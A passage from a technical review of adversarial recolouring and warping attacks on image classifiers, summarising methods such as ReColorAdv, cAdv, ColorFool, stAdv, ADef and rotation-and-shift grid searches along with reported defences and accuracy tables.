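Most of the restriction therefore comes from the truncation to two eigenvectors, which confines the attack to a plane where the attacker sets two numbers instead of thousands. The truncation doesn't approximate M⁻¹. At least 2N directions tie for the lowest penalty, so the penalty doesn't determine which plane is used. Because the paper gives no rule for choosing between these directions, the choice depends on rounding errors and the details of the numerical routine. One pair of directions might produce a gentle tint, and another with the same penalty might produce speckle.

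A small penalty on the size of every change, which the same paper includes in its formula for warps, would make the matrix invertible but wouldn't remove the speckle. As the penalty shrinks, the solution approaches a scaled projection of the gradient onto the changes that are otherwise unpenalised, which span at least two thirds of all dimensions.

Recolouring the toy cow with the two-eigenvector version made the network less confident but did not change the label it assigned. Even two patterns can therefore be combined in a way that reduces a classifier's confidence, but this is a single image, and Luo and colleagues report no success rate for recolouring.

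### Random shifts of hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one number and the saturation by another, without using a gradient. It keeps each pixel's brightness fixed, measured as "value", the largest of its red, green and blue strengths. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so it wraps around when it passes the end, while saturation stops at 0 and 1.

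The attacker runs up to 1,000 trials, stopping as soon as the classifier's label changes. Each trial uses a random hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a random saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens steadily. The first trial changes only hue, and the attacker tries large saturation changes only after smaller ones have failed.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The drop implies that the attack succeeded on at least 93.9% of the images the network had classified correctly. For more than 14% of images, a single random hue was enough. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel noise did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the success rate against VGG16 was only 35.4%, or about three of the nine wrong labels per image.

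Holding value fixed only partly protects edges, because colours with the same value can differ in luminance. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow is about 13 times as luminous. Rotating hue by 180 degrees swaps them, so a bright yellow flower on a dark blue cloth becomes a dark blue flower on a bright yellow cloth. The outline stays in place, but its contrast reverses. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in brightness, although the attack is meant to isolate colour.

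Cutting saturation can erase an edge. A pure red berry and a pure green leaf both have a value of 1, so both turn white when their saturation reaches zero. Hosseini and Poovendran prefer small saturation shifts, mainly to keep the picture looking natural, which also makes lost edges less common.

### One map for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) pointed out in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that the attack can also turn skies green and grass purple, because it does not limit hue. Their alternative, ReColorAdv, applies a single function f to the colour of every pixel, so an area of one exact colour stays flat. For example, if f slightly lightens one shade of red, it does so wherever that shade occurs.

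To make f flexible, Laidlaw and Feizi lay a grid over the space of colours and let the attacker choose a new colour for each grid point. A colour between grid points gets a weighted average of the choices at the eight surrounding corners. There are two further restrictions:

- No coordinate of a colour may move by more than a set amount. In red, green and blue this is 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual noise budget for CIFAR-10.
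- A penalty discourages neighbouring grid points from moving differently, so that similar colours change in similar ways and gradual shading stays gradual.

The attacker then adjusts the grid by projected gradient descent, using 300 steps in the main tests. Clipping enforces the bound after each step, while a penalty encourages smoothness.

The stronger version of the attack works in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour and in which distances roughly match the differences people see. It can change each rescaled coordinate by at most 0.06. Laidlaw and Feizi say this equals 6 units of lightness and 3 units of each colour coordinate, but their scaling formula gives 12 units for each colour coordinate.

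They tested ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, alone and together with two other attacks: pixel noise of up to 8/255 and the flow-field warp from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of all test images that the network classified correctly, so images it got wrong before the attack count as errors.

| Training | No attack | Recolouring | Noise | Warp | Recolouring + noise | All three |
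|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Against noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Against all three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

TRADES, a training method designed to make classifiers resistant to noise, protected against recolouring better than any other method in these tests, including training on recoloured images.

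Recolouring was the weakest of the three attacks against every network in the table, but it made the others much stronger when combined with them. The TRADES network classified 53.6% of images correctly under noise and 22.0% under noise plus recolouring. Some of that drop is expected because a combined attacker can do anything either attacker can do alone, and more.

Laidlaw and Feizi prove, for a simple case, that combining two kinds of attack can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have the value 0.5. One attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and another may darken or lighten the whole picture by up to 10%. Together they can darken both pixels to 0.45 and then raise the first to 0.48. The first attacker can't reach this result alone, because the second pixel has moved by 0.05. The second attacker can't either, because darkening or lightening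 the whole picture keeps equal pixels equal.

Laidlaw and Feizi argue that recolouring combined with noise is still hard to see. They measured visible difference without human viewers, using LPIPS, a score that compares the activations two pictures produce inside a neural network. Adding recolouring to noise raised the score only slightly, and sometimes lowered it.

The accuracies in the table are upper limits on how well these networks resist attack, because a longer search might find more failures. The TRADES network's accuracy under recolouring fell from 64.8% to 59.2% when the search ran for 300 steps instead of 100.

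Converting every picture to greyscale did not protect against ReColorAdv. The accuracy of a network with ordinary training on greyscale pictures still fell from 88.3% to 4.1%. ReColorAdv can change lightness as well as colour, and changes in lightness survive the conversion.

The noise-trained network in the table kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, whereas Mądry and colleagues' network kept only 8.4% under Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack. The networks differ, but so do the sizes of the colour changes. The hue and saturation attack can turn red into blue, while ReColorAdv moves each colour only a short distance. Training against small pixel changes seems to help against small recolourings but not much against large ones.

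Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, report that adversarial training protects poorly against attacks it didn't include, and that further training on a new attack can weaken a network's resistance to earlier ones. They reduced both problems by penalising the network during training when an attack moved its raw class scores far from those for the original image. In tests with ℓ2 noise, flow-field warps and ReColorAdv at its original bound of 0.06, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of the three attacks by 5.48%.

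### Steering a colourisation network

Both of these attacks treat a colour the same way wherever it occurs, even though a road has fewer plausible colours than an umbrella. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack called cAdv. To keep colours plausible, it uses a colourisation network, which is trained to add natural colours to greyscale photographs.

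The colourisation network takes three inputs: the lightness of the picture, a set of colour hints, and a mask that marks where the hints apply. Normally a person supplies the hints, for instance by marking a shirt as red. In cAdv, the attacker removes the picture's colours and lets the network put new ones back. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group the pixels of the original picture into eight clusters by colour.
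2. Use the colourisation network's own uncertainty to find the clusters with the least ambiguous colours, such as grey roads.
3. Take 50 hints from the original colours in those clusters, so that these areas start close to their true colours.
4. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss through both networks, and repeatedly adjust the hints and the mask until the classifier returns the chosen wrong label with a stable confidence.

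Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the weights of the colourisation network, which made the attack easier but produced unrealistic colours. In one case, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled a picture of a car as a tench, a kind of fish.

The cAdv paper reports tests on ImageNet pictures from ten classes, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. With hints from four clusters, cAdv made ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label for 99.78% of pictures and VGG19 for 100%. The hue and saturation attack succeeded on only 1.20% in the paper's own ImageNet test. That attack has two numbers to adjust, and few of the pictures it can make will be given any particular one of the 999 wrong labels.

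Bhattad and colleagues also tested their images on an adversarially trained 152-layer ResNet, and between 10.0% and 19.4% fooled it, depending on the number of clusters. But they had computed the images against the ordinary ResNet-50, so these figures are weak evidence of how the defended network would fare against an attacker who used that network's gradients.

cAdv keeps the lightness input fixed, so it preserves edges in lightness, but it can still create new edges in colour. Bhattad and colleagues noticed blobs that differed from their surroundings in colour but not in luminance. They suggest that such blobs are rare in photographs, where colour mostly changes at the edges of objects, and that classifiers may fail on them because their training images contained none.

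To check whether the altered pictures looked natural, the researchers recruited 598 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed an altered picture and its original for three seconds, and the participant picked the more realistic one. A score of 0.5 would mean people chose the altered picture as often as the original.

| Clusters supplying hints | Share choosing the cAdv picture |
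|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.437 |
| 4 | 0.473 |
| 8 | 0.476 |

Using hints from more clusters kept the colours closer to the original and made the pictures more convincing, but it also made the attack easier to undo. After JPEG compression, 38.22% of the eight-cluster pictures still fooled the classifier, compared with 52.33% of the one-cluster pictures.

Bhattad and colleagues reasonably conclude that people had a hard time telling the pictures apart, but this doesn't mean that people couldn't. Each attack received at least 6,000 judgements, which would give a standard error of about 0.0065 if the judgements were independent. A score of 0.473 would then be four standard errors below chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the same people and pictures appeared repeatedly, but the scores of 0.427 and 0.437 are too low to attribute to chance.

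### Different limits for sky, grass and skin

ColorFool puts the knowledge of plausible colours into explicit rules. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, use a segmentation network, which divides a picture into regions such as wall, tree and person. They then shift colours in Lab, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Lightness stays fixed. The permitted shifts depend on the region:

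- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation has to stay on the green and yellow sides of the two colour coordinates.
- Sky and water have to stay on the green and blue sides.
- Everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour.

The search is random, like Hosseini and Poovendran's. Each trial draws new shifts within the permitted ranges, and the attacker scales them down in early trials to try small changes first. All pixels in a region shift by the same amount, so its internal edges and textures largely survive. Edges are more likely to change at the boundaries between regions. If the segmentation network misses part of a tree, for example, the attack can create a colour edge through the leaves. Lightness can also drift a little, because some combinations of lightness and colour can't be represented in red, green and blue, and the attack has to move them back into range.

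Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with a version without special rules for regions, and with their own implementation of the hue and saturation attack. They measured success as the share of all images whose predicted label changed, including images the network had already misclassified.

| Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
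| Hue and saturation | 88.9% | 99.4% | 86.3% |
| ColorFool without region rules | 94.8% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 99.5% | 97.5% |

Keeping people, plants, sky and water in believable colours lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet pictures by about three percentage points against ResNet-50 and by only 0.3 against the older, less accurate AlexNet. Attackers evidently still have many effective colour changes under these rules.

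ColorFool also withstood a defence that made noise attacks less effective. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested a 110-layer ResNet whose training on CIFAR-10 included adversarial noise and an extra loss to keep the classes apart. The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, succeeded on 96.9% of images with ordinary training and 50.0% with the defence, while ColorFool's success rate rose from 99.4% to 99.9%.

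Their evidence that the pictures look natural is weaker. They used NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. On ImageNet pictures altered to fool ResNet-50, ColorFool scored 5.24 and the untouched originals 5.23. But the version without region rules also scored 5.24, even though Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe its colours as unrealistic. NIMA evidently doesn't measure how natural the colours look, which is what the rules are meant to protect.

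### Parameters, gradients and plausibility

The methods differ widely in how much they let the attacker choose and in what keeps the choice plausible.

| Method | Numbers the attacker sets | Search | What keeps colours plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 2 for the toy cow | One gradient step | An edge penalty, cut down to two patterns |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 2 | Up to 1,000 random trials | Fixed value, small saturation shifts first |
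| ReColorAdv | 49,152 in CIELUV | Gradient, 300 steps | One bounded, smooth map for all pixels |
| cAdv | Up to 3 per pixel | Gradient through two networks | A colourisation network and true-colour hints |
| ColorFool | 2 per region | Random trials | Colour ranges for each kind of region |

The number of parameters in an attack is a poor guide to how freely it can change a picture's colours. ReColorAdv has 16 times as many parameters as a CIFAR-10 picture has colour values, but such a picture contains at most 1,024 different colours, so most of the grid has no effect on it. The bound, the smoothness penalty and the rule that equal colours stay equal restrict the attack. In cAdv, the hints and mask together contain as many numbers as the picture, but the colourisation network prevents them from producing arbitrary noise.

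Within a single method, however, extra parameters let the attacker succeed with smaller changes. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, replaced each pixel's colour p with Ap + b, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix and b a list of three numbers, giving 12 parameters for the whole picture. They then sorted pixels into 8 or 16 groups by colour and gave each group its own A and b, for up to 96 or 192 parameters. Each time, they used gradients to look for a picture to which the classifier would assign a chosen wrong label.

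They measured the results with SSIM, a score of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the average rose from 0.848 with one group to 0.934 with eight and 0.941 with sixteen. For photographs of house numbers, it rose from 0.635 to 0.838 and then 0.842. Most of the improvement came from going from one group to eight. Chen and colleagues point out that with one group per pixel the attack becomes ordinary pixel noise, so adding groups moves it from recolouring towards noise.

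Gradients matter most when the attacker wants a particular label. When any wrong label would do, trying random values for a few parameters changed the prediction for roughly nine in ten images in these early tests. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label from ImageNet's thousand, random values for two parameters almost never worked, while cAdv, which uses gradients and many more parameters, almost always succeeded.

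Recolouring can still fool networks trained to resist adversarial noise. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist noise of up to 4/255: the hue and saturation attack, cAdv, and Natural Color Fool, a newer method that takes region colours from a collection of real scenes. All three produced pictures that fooled the network, though the human raters could tell the pictures had been altered.

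## How can an image be warped adversarially?

A warp moves parts of the picture without changing their colours. The attacker can give each pixel its own displacement, which takes two numbers per pixel, or rotate and shift the whole picture, which takes three numbers in total. Attackers who set thousands of displacements rely on the loss gradient. For a rotation and a shift, trying many combinations works much better than using the gradient.

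### Turning the loss gradient into motion

Luo and colleagues start by assuming brightness constancy, which means that a small part of a scene keeps its brightness when it moves. Suppose the brightness at some pixel increases by *a* per pixel to the right and by *b* per pixel downwards. If the content there moves right by *u* and down by *w*, the pixel now shows what was above and to the left of it, so for small movements its value changes by −(*au* + *bw*).

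Multiplying this by the loss gradient g at that pixel gives the change in the loss:

−(d₁u + d₂w), where d₁ = ga and d₂ = gb

The pair (−d₁, −d₂) acts like a force on the pixel's content, pushing it in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For example, if brightening the pixel would raise the loss, the force pulls brighter content towards that pixel. The force is zero in flat areas, because moving their content changes nothing. In the level picture of the sea, all the force is on the horizon and points straight up or down.

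If every pixel followed its own force, the picture would break up. Luo and colleagues therefore charge for movement, and charge extra when neighbours move differently. With u, w, d₁ and d₂ now standing for lists with one entry per pixel, the attacker maximises

−(d₁ᵀu + d₂ᵀw) − ½α(‖u‖² + ‖w‖²) − ½β(uᵀPu + wᵀPw)

Here α is the price of any movement and β the price of uneven movement. The matrix P is built so that uᵀPu adds up the squared differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

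u = −(1/α)(I + γP)⁻¹d₁ and w = −(1/α)(I + γP)⁻¹d₂

where I is the identity matrix and γ = β/α. The inverse matrix now smooths forces instead of pixel changes, with γ controlling how far the smoothing spreads and α the overall size of the warp. For three pixels in a row, with α = 1 and γ = 100, a force of 1 on the middle pixel alone moves all three by about 0.33, which is almost a rigid shift. Equal forces that push the outer two pixels in opposite directions move them by only about 0.01.

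The matrix I + γP depends only on the image's dimensions and γ, so an attacker can invert it once and reuse the inverse for every image of that size, whatever the classifier. Luo's recolouring needs a new matrix for each image. The inverse holds about a million numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, but 8 billion for an image of 299 × 299 pixels, which takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes each. Luo and colleagues name memory as a limitation. An attacker can avoid storing the inverse, because with the usual treatment of borders a fast cosine transform applies the same smoothing directly.

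### A garbage truck and a rugby ball

Luo and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a garbage truck, which their ResNet had labelled correctly with 60.95% confidence. After the warp, the network labelled it "minibus" with 33.90% confidence. They point out that the warp raised the back of the truck, as on many minibuses. Another warp led the network to label a redbone, a breed of dog, as a "boxer" with 19.34% confidence. The warp seemed to pull a white cloth onto the dog's leg, and boxers often have white patches. These explanations are plausible, but Luo and colleagues arrived at them after seeing the new labels.

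A rugby ball was harder to disguise. The network initially gave the correct label 99.34% confidence, and one warp designed to move the prediction away from that label reduced this only to 97.94%. The warp pulled the ends of the ball outwards and pressed its sides in. After ten rounds, the network gave "ski" 65.52% confidence and "rugby ball" 0.18%. But by then the ball was too flat for anyone to recognise, so the image does not meet the requirement that people still give it the same label.

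Luo and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which warps the picture towards the most probable wrong label, at first "volleyball". One step raised the probability of "volleyball" from 0.30% to 1.43% and lowered that of "rugby ball" to 96.69%. The warp pushed the sides of the ball outwards, making it rounder. About halfway through ten rounds, "baseball" became the most probable wrong label, and the run ended with "baseball" at 49.41% and "rugby ball" at 26.43%. Luo and colleagues note that the final object looks like a baseball, so it is hard to tell whether the network made an error or correctly classified a changed shape.

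The penalties limit each round separately, so ten modest warps can add up to a drastic one. Luo and colleagues' examples show that a single step can change a label, but they give no success rate over a dataset.

### stAdv: searching for a smooth flow

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, introduced stAdv, an attack that searches iteratively for a flow field that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label. The flow field assigns each pixel of the new image a displacement that points back to a place in the original. If that place falls between pixels, the new value is a weighted average of the four around it. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to its right-hand neighbour with value 0.8 gets the value 0.35. These averages vary smoothly enough with the displacements for the attacker to compute gradients.

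The attacker minimises

L_adv + τL_flow

The first term is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, and it stays at zero once the target class scores highest. The second term sums the length of the difference in displacement between neighbouring pixels. The weight τ was 0.05 in the main tests, and the solver was L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the objective's curvature from successive gradients.

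Luo's penalty squares the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, whereas stAdv's does not, so they allow different kinds of warp. Suppose the displacement has to change by one pixel between two parts of a picture. stAdv's penalty is 1 whether the change is a sudden jump or ten steps of 0.1. A squared penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 in total for the ten steps. Luo's method therefore spreads the change out, while stAdv can make it abruptly at a boundary with no extra penalty. stAdv also has no penalty for moving the whole picture together.

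The attack rarely failed against undefended networks. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, it succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of images for three networks. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images for a ResNet-32 and 98.84% for a wide ResNet-34. The networks classified between 93.16% and 99.11% of images correctly before the attack, so images they already misclassified could have changed these rates only slightly.

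The displacements were largest near the outlines of objects, as the force formula predicts. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow was on the bike, whether the target class was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat.

Xiao and colleagues then tested networks trained on pixel noise, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The three training methods used one-step noise, noise computed against several networks, and PGD. The table gives the range of success rates across these methods.

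| Defended networks | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three designs | 1.5–9.0% | 0.9–4.6% | 28.1–50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 36.9–49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 29.6–31.7% |

The defences worked much less well against warps than against noise. Their results in this table are probably too favourable, because Xiao and colleagues seem to have computed the images against the original networks and then tested the defended ones on them. A noise-trained ResNet-32 did even worse in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests with the same kind of warp.

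Another defence replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before the network classifies the picture. This raised accuracy on stAdv's CIFAR-10 images to between 45% and 50%, compared with about 70% for fast-gradient noise and 80% for Carlini–Wagner noise. But when the attackers included the averaging step in the network they attacked, stAdv's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

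### ADef: the shortest step to a wrong label

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) searches for small warps with a method that needs less computation. It adapts DeepFool, an earlier attack that uses the current gradient to estimate how much the image must change to get a different label, and then changes it by that much.

Let f be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so f is negative until the label changes. ADef multiplies the gradient of f by the brightness slopes at each pixel, which gives a field d of the same form as Luo's. For a colour picture, it adds up the products for the three colours. The smallest displacement field, in total squared length, that would close the gap if f changed linearly is

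−f · d / ‖d‖²

The sign differs from Luo's because these displacements, like stAdv's, point back to the original. To keep the warp smooth, ADef blurs d twice with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby pixels, and rescales the result so it still closes the gap. It then warps the picture and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

Alaifari and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images and counted an attack as a success if the label changed and no pixel moved more than three pixels. On ImageNet, ADef succeeded on 98.94% of images against Inception-v3 and 99.78% against a 101-layer ResNet, usually in about four steps. The largest displacement in each image averaged only 0.60 and 0.56 pixels, respectively. But some pixel value typically changed by about 0.2, or roughly 50/255, well over the limit usually set for noise attacks.

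A wider filter makes the warp smoother but the attack harder, as their tests on Inception-v3 show.

| Width of the filter (standard deviation, pixels) | Success rate | Average largest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 |

Some of the failures at large widths come from the three-pixel limit. Alaifari and colleagues point out that the limit is strict for very smooth warps, which can move large parts of a picture together without looking distorted.

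Alaifari and colleagues also trained two MNIST networks against PGD noise and, separately, against ADef's warps. ADef's success rate was 6.67% and 20.35% against the noise-trained networks, and 54.16% and 45.07% against the warp-trained ones, so training on noise protected better against ADef than training on its warps. The researchers wanted ImageNet tests before drawing conclusions. MNIST is unusual because its digits are nearly black and white and the noise budget of 0.3 is very large.

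ADef reached 20.35% on a network with the same design as one in the stAdv tests, where stAdv reached 28.13% after PGD training. The results are fairly close, though only ADef limited the displacement.

### A limit measured in pixels

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, criticised stAdv for having no explicit limit on displacement, which makes it hard to compare networks or attacks fairly. They limited the length of every displacement. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the image's width.

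Their attack runs PGD on the flow field. At each step, it rescales every pixel's gradient vector to a fixed length, adds it to the pixel's displacement, and shortens any displacement that exceeds the limit. It then applies the total displacement to the original image, because warping the image repeatedly would blur it. Twenty steps reduced the accuracy of an ordinary wide ResNet from 95.6% to 0.1%, and that of a network trained on PGD noise from 85.7% to 45.6%.

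Even with a limit of 0.3 pixels, a sideways move can change a pixel's value by 0.18, or 46/255, at an edge with a contrast of 0.6. The attack also has no smoothness penalty, so its warps can resemble strong pixel noise near outlines and textures. For ImageNet pictures, *NAPPure* (2025) both limits movement to 1.2 pixels and smooths the warp with a Gaussian filter of width 1.5.

Attackers can also set fewer displacements. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps radar images by moving a set of control points and interpolating between them with thin-plate splines, smooth surfaces modelled on a bent metal sheet. The attacker chooses only two numbers per control point.

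### Three numbers instead of thousands

Engstrom and colleagues reduced the warp to an angle θ and two shifts, s and t. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (p, q) moves to

(p cos θ − q sin θ + s, p sin θ + q cos θ + t)

The limits were 30 degrees of rotation either way and shifts of 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 24 for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching this space:

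- Gradient search starts from random values and takes 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers, each 1% of the allowed range.
- Grid search tries 31 angles with 5 values for each shift, 775 combinations in all.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten random combinations and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks over all test images, including those they got wrong before the attack.

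| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Since the grid includes the unmoved picture, these figures also give the attack's success rate on images that the networks had classified correctly, which was 74% for MNIST, 97% for CIFAR-10 and 59% for ImageNet. Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 24.7% with a grid of rotations alone and to 66.2% with a grid of shifts alone. On ImageNet, it fell to 45.0% with rotations and 60.4% with shifts.

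### Why the gradient search does worse

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, searching for a transformation with 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as applying a single random one. For an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, accuracy was slightly higher on the images from the gradient search (66.05%) than on the unmodified images (65.96%).

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as the rotation angle and one shift varied. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the plots had many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST, there were fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fooled a network also fell in separate ranges. PGD on pixel noise doesn't have this difficulty. Mądry and colleagues found that it reached similar losses from different starting points.

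The gradient search of Zhang and Wang worked well on flow fields, which have far more parameters, probably because the content doesn't have to move as far. With two numbers for every pixel, an attacker can fool a network by moving content less than a pixel, and the gradient stays reliable over such a short distance. A ten-degree rotation of a CIFAR-10 picture moves the middle of each side by almost three pixels, which is too far for the original gradient to remain reliable.

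For the same reason, Engstrom and colleagues doubted that ManiFool, the projection method of Kanbak and colleagues, comes close to the true worst case. ManiFool's close agreement with a grid method was shown only on handwritten digits.

Random guessing works well when many transformations fool the network. If 20% of them fool it on a given image, ten random draws will include at least one that works 89% of the time, but if only 1% do, the chance is just under 10%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had few fooling transformations, but for a sizeable minority of images, 20% or more of the transformations in the grid fooled the network.

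A grid can still miss the worst combination between its points. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, tested this with GeoRobust, a program that divides the range of parameters into boxes, tests the centre of each and keeps subdividing the most promising ones. They allowed rotations of 20 degrees, shifts of 22.4 pixels and scaling by 10%. The accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 74% to 46% under both GeoRobust and their grid search, and to 49% under random draws. So a fine enough grid gets close to the worst case, at least with four parameters.

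### Black corners and lost edges

Under these attacks, a network might fail because part of the object has moved out of the frame or because black pixels fill the uncovered space.

To test whether the networks failed because part of the picture had left the frame, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded every picture with a black border wide enough to prevent this, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content can't explain those failures.

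For the second, they filled the gaps in CIFAR-10 pictures with a mirror image of the picture's edge. An ordinary network kept 5.4% accuracy under grid search, compared with 8.1% when they used black in the same test. Black corners are therefore not the main cause either. (The main test had given 2.8% with black filling, although the set-up was supposedly the same.)

The way the empty areas of a transformed picture are filled affects what a network learns from it. A network trained on random transformations with black filling kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack with black filling, but 40.6% when the attack used mirrored edges. Training with both kinds of filling brought the two figures closer, to 57.0% and 52.6% respectively.

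The ordinary networks in the main tests were trained with random crops, which shift the object within the frame and are standard for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without the crops, accuracy under grid search fell further, from 31.4% to 16.5% on ImageNet and from 2.8% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10.

### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

The obvious remedy is to add randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training set. This almost solved the problem on MNIST and helped a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points.

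Engstrom and colleagues then adapted adversarial training. Running the full grid for every training picture would have taken too long, and the gradient search was too weak, so each time a picture came up in training, they drew ten random transformations of it and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times as long.

The other defence works when the network is in use. It classifies several random versions of the incoming picture, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and returns the most common label. The table shows each defence's accuracy on untouched pictures and under grid search.

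| Defence | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations | 95.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3% | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 and voting | 97.0% | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |
| The same, with a wider training range | 98.5% | 93.4% | 81.5% | 73.4% | 56.2% |

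The wider range covered rotations of up to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts. It allows for voting, which can add 15 degrees to an attacker's 30 and so produce angles that would otherwise be absent from training.

Worst-of-10 training accounts for most of the improvement on ImageNet and does not lower accuracy on untouched pictures. Voting helps less, and on its own it lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on untouched pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%, because that network also makes mistakes on random rotations. Even with the best ImageNet defence, the attacker could still fool the network on about a quarter of the pictures it classified correctly without an attack.

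Training on pixel noise gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Under a grid search for the worst combination of the two, a noise-trained network kept 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it kept 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues combined noise with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

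### Newer networks

Vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compare them with one another, have the same weakness. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports a grid attack with 2,511 combinations on ImageNet networks. Transformers with 16 × 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of similar size, but those with 32 × 32-pixel patches did noticeably worse.

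Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet networks, using the same limits on rotation, shift and scaling as before. The accuracy of a transformer with 16 × 16 patches fell from 81.4% to 41.2%. The best performer, a large version of the transformer BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. They concluded that networks with more parameters are more robust, but this holds only weakly across families of networks, although it holds within several of them. For example, a ResNet-50 kept 54.0% accuracy with less than a third as many parameters as the transformer that fell to 41.2%.

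Redesigning a network can remove most of its weakness to shifts. Many networks shrink an image in stages by keeping only some of the values at each stage. A one-pixel shift changes which values are kept, and fine detail can then turn into a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, filtered out the finest detail before each reduction and changed the other parts of a transformer whose output depended on position. They tested it with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, so no empty space needs filling. The worst of the whole-pixel shifts they tested reduced an ordinary transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%, but the redesigned one's only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The new design needs more computation and doesn't address rotations.

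## How much does a smaller search space protect the model?

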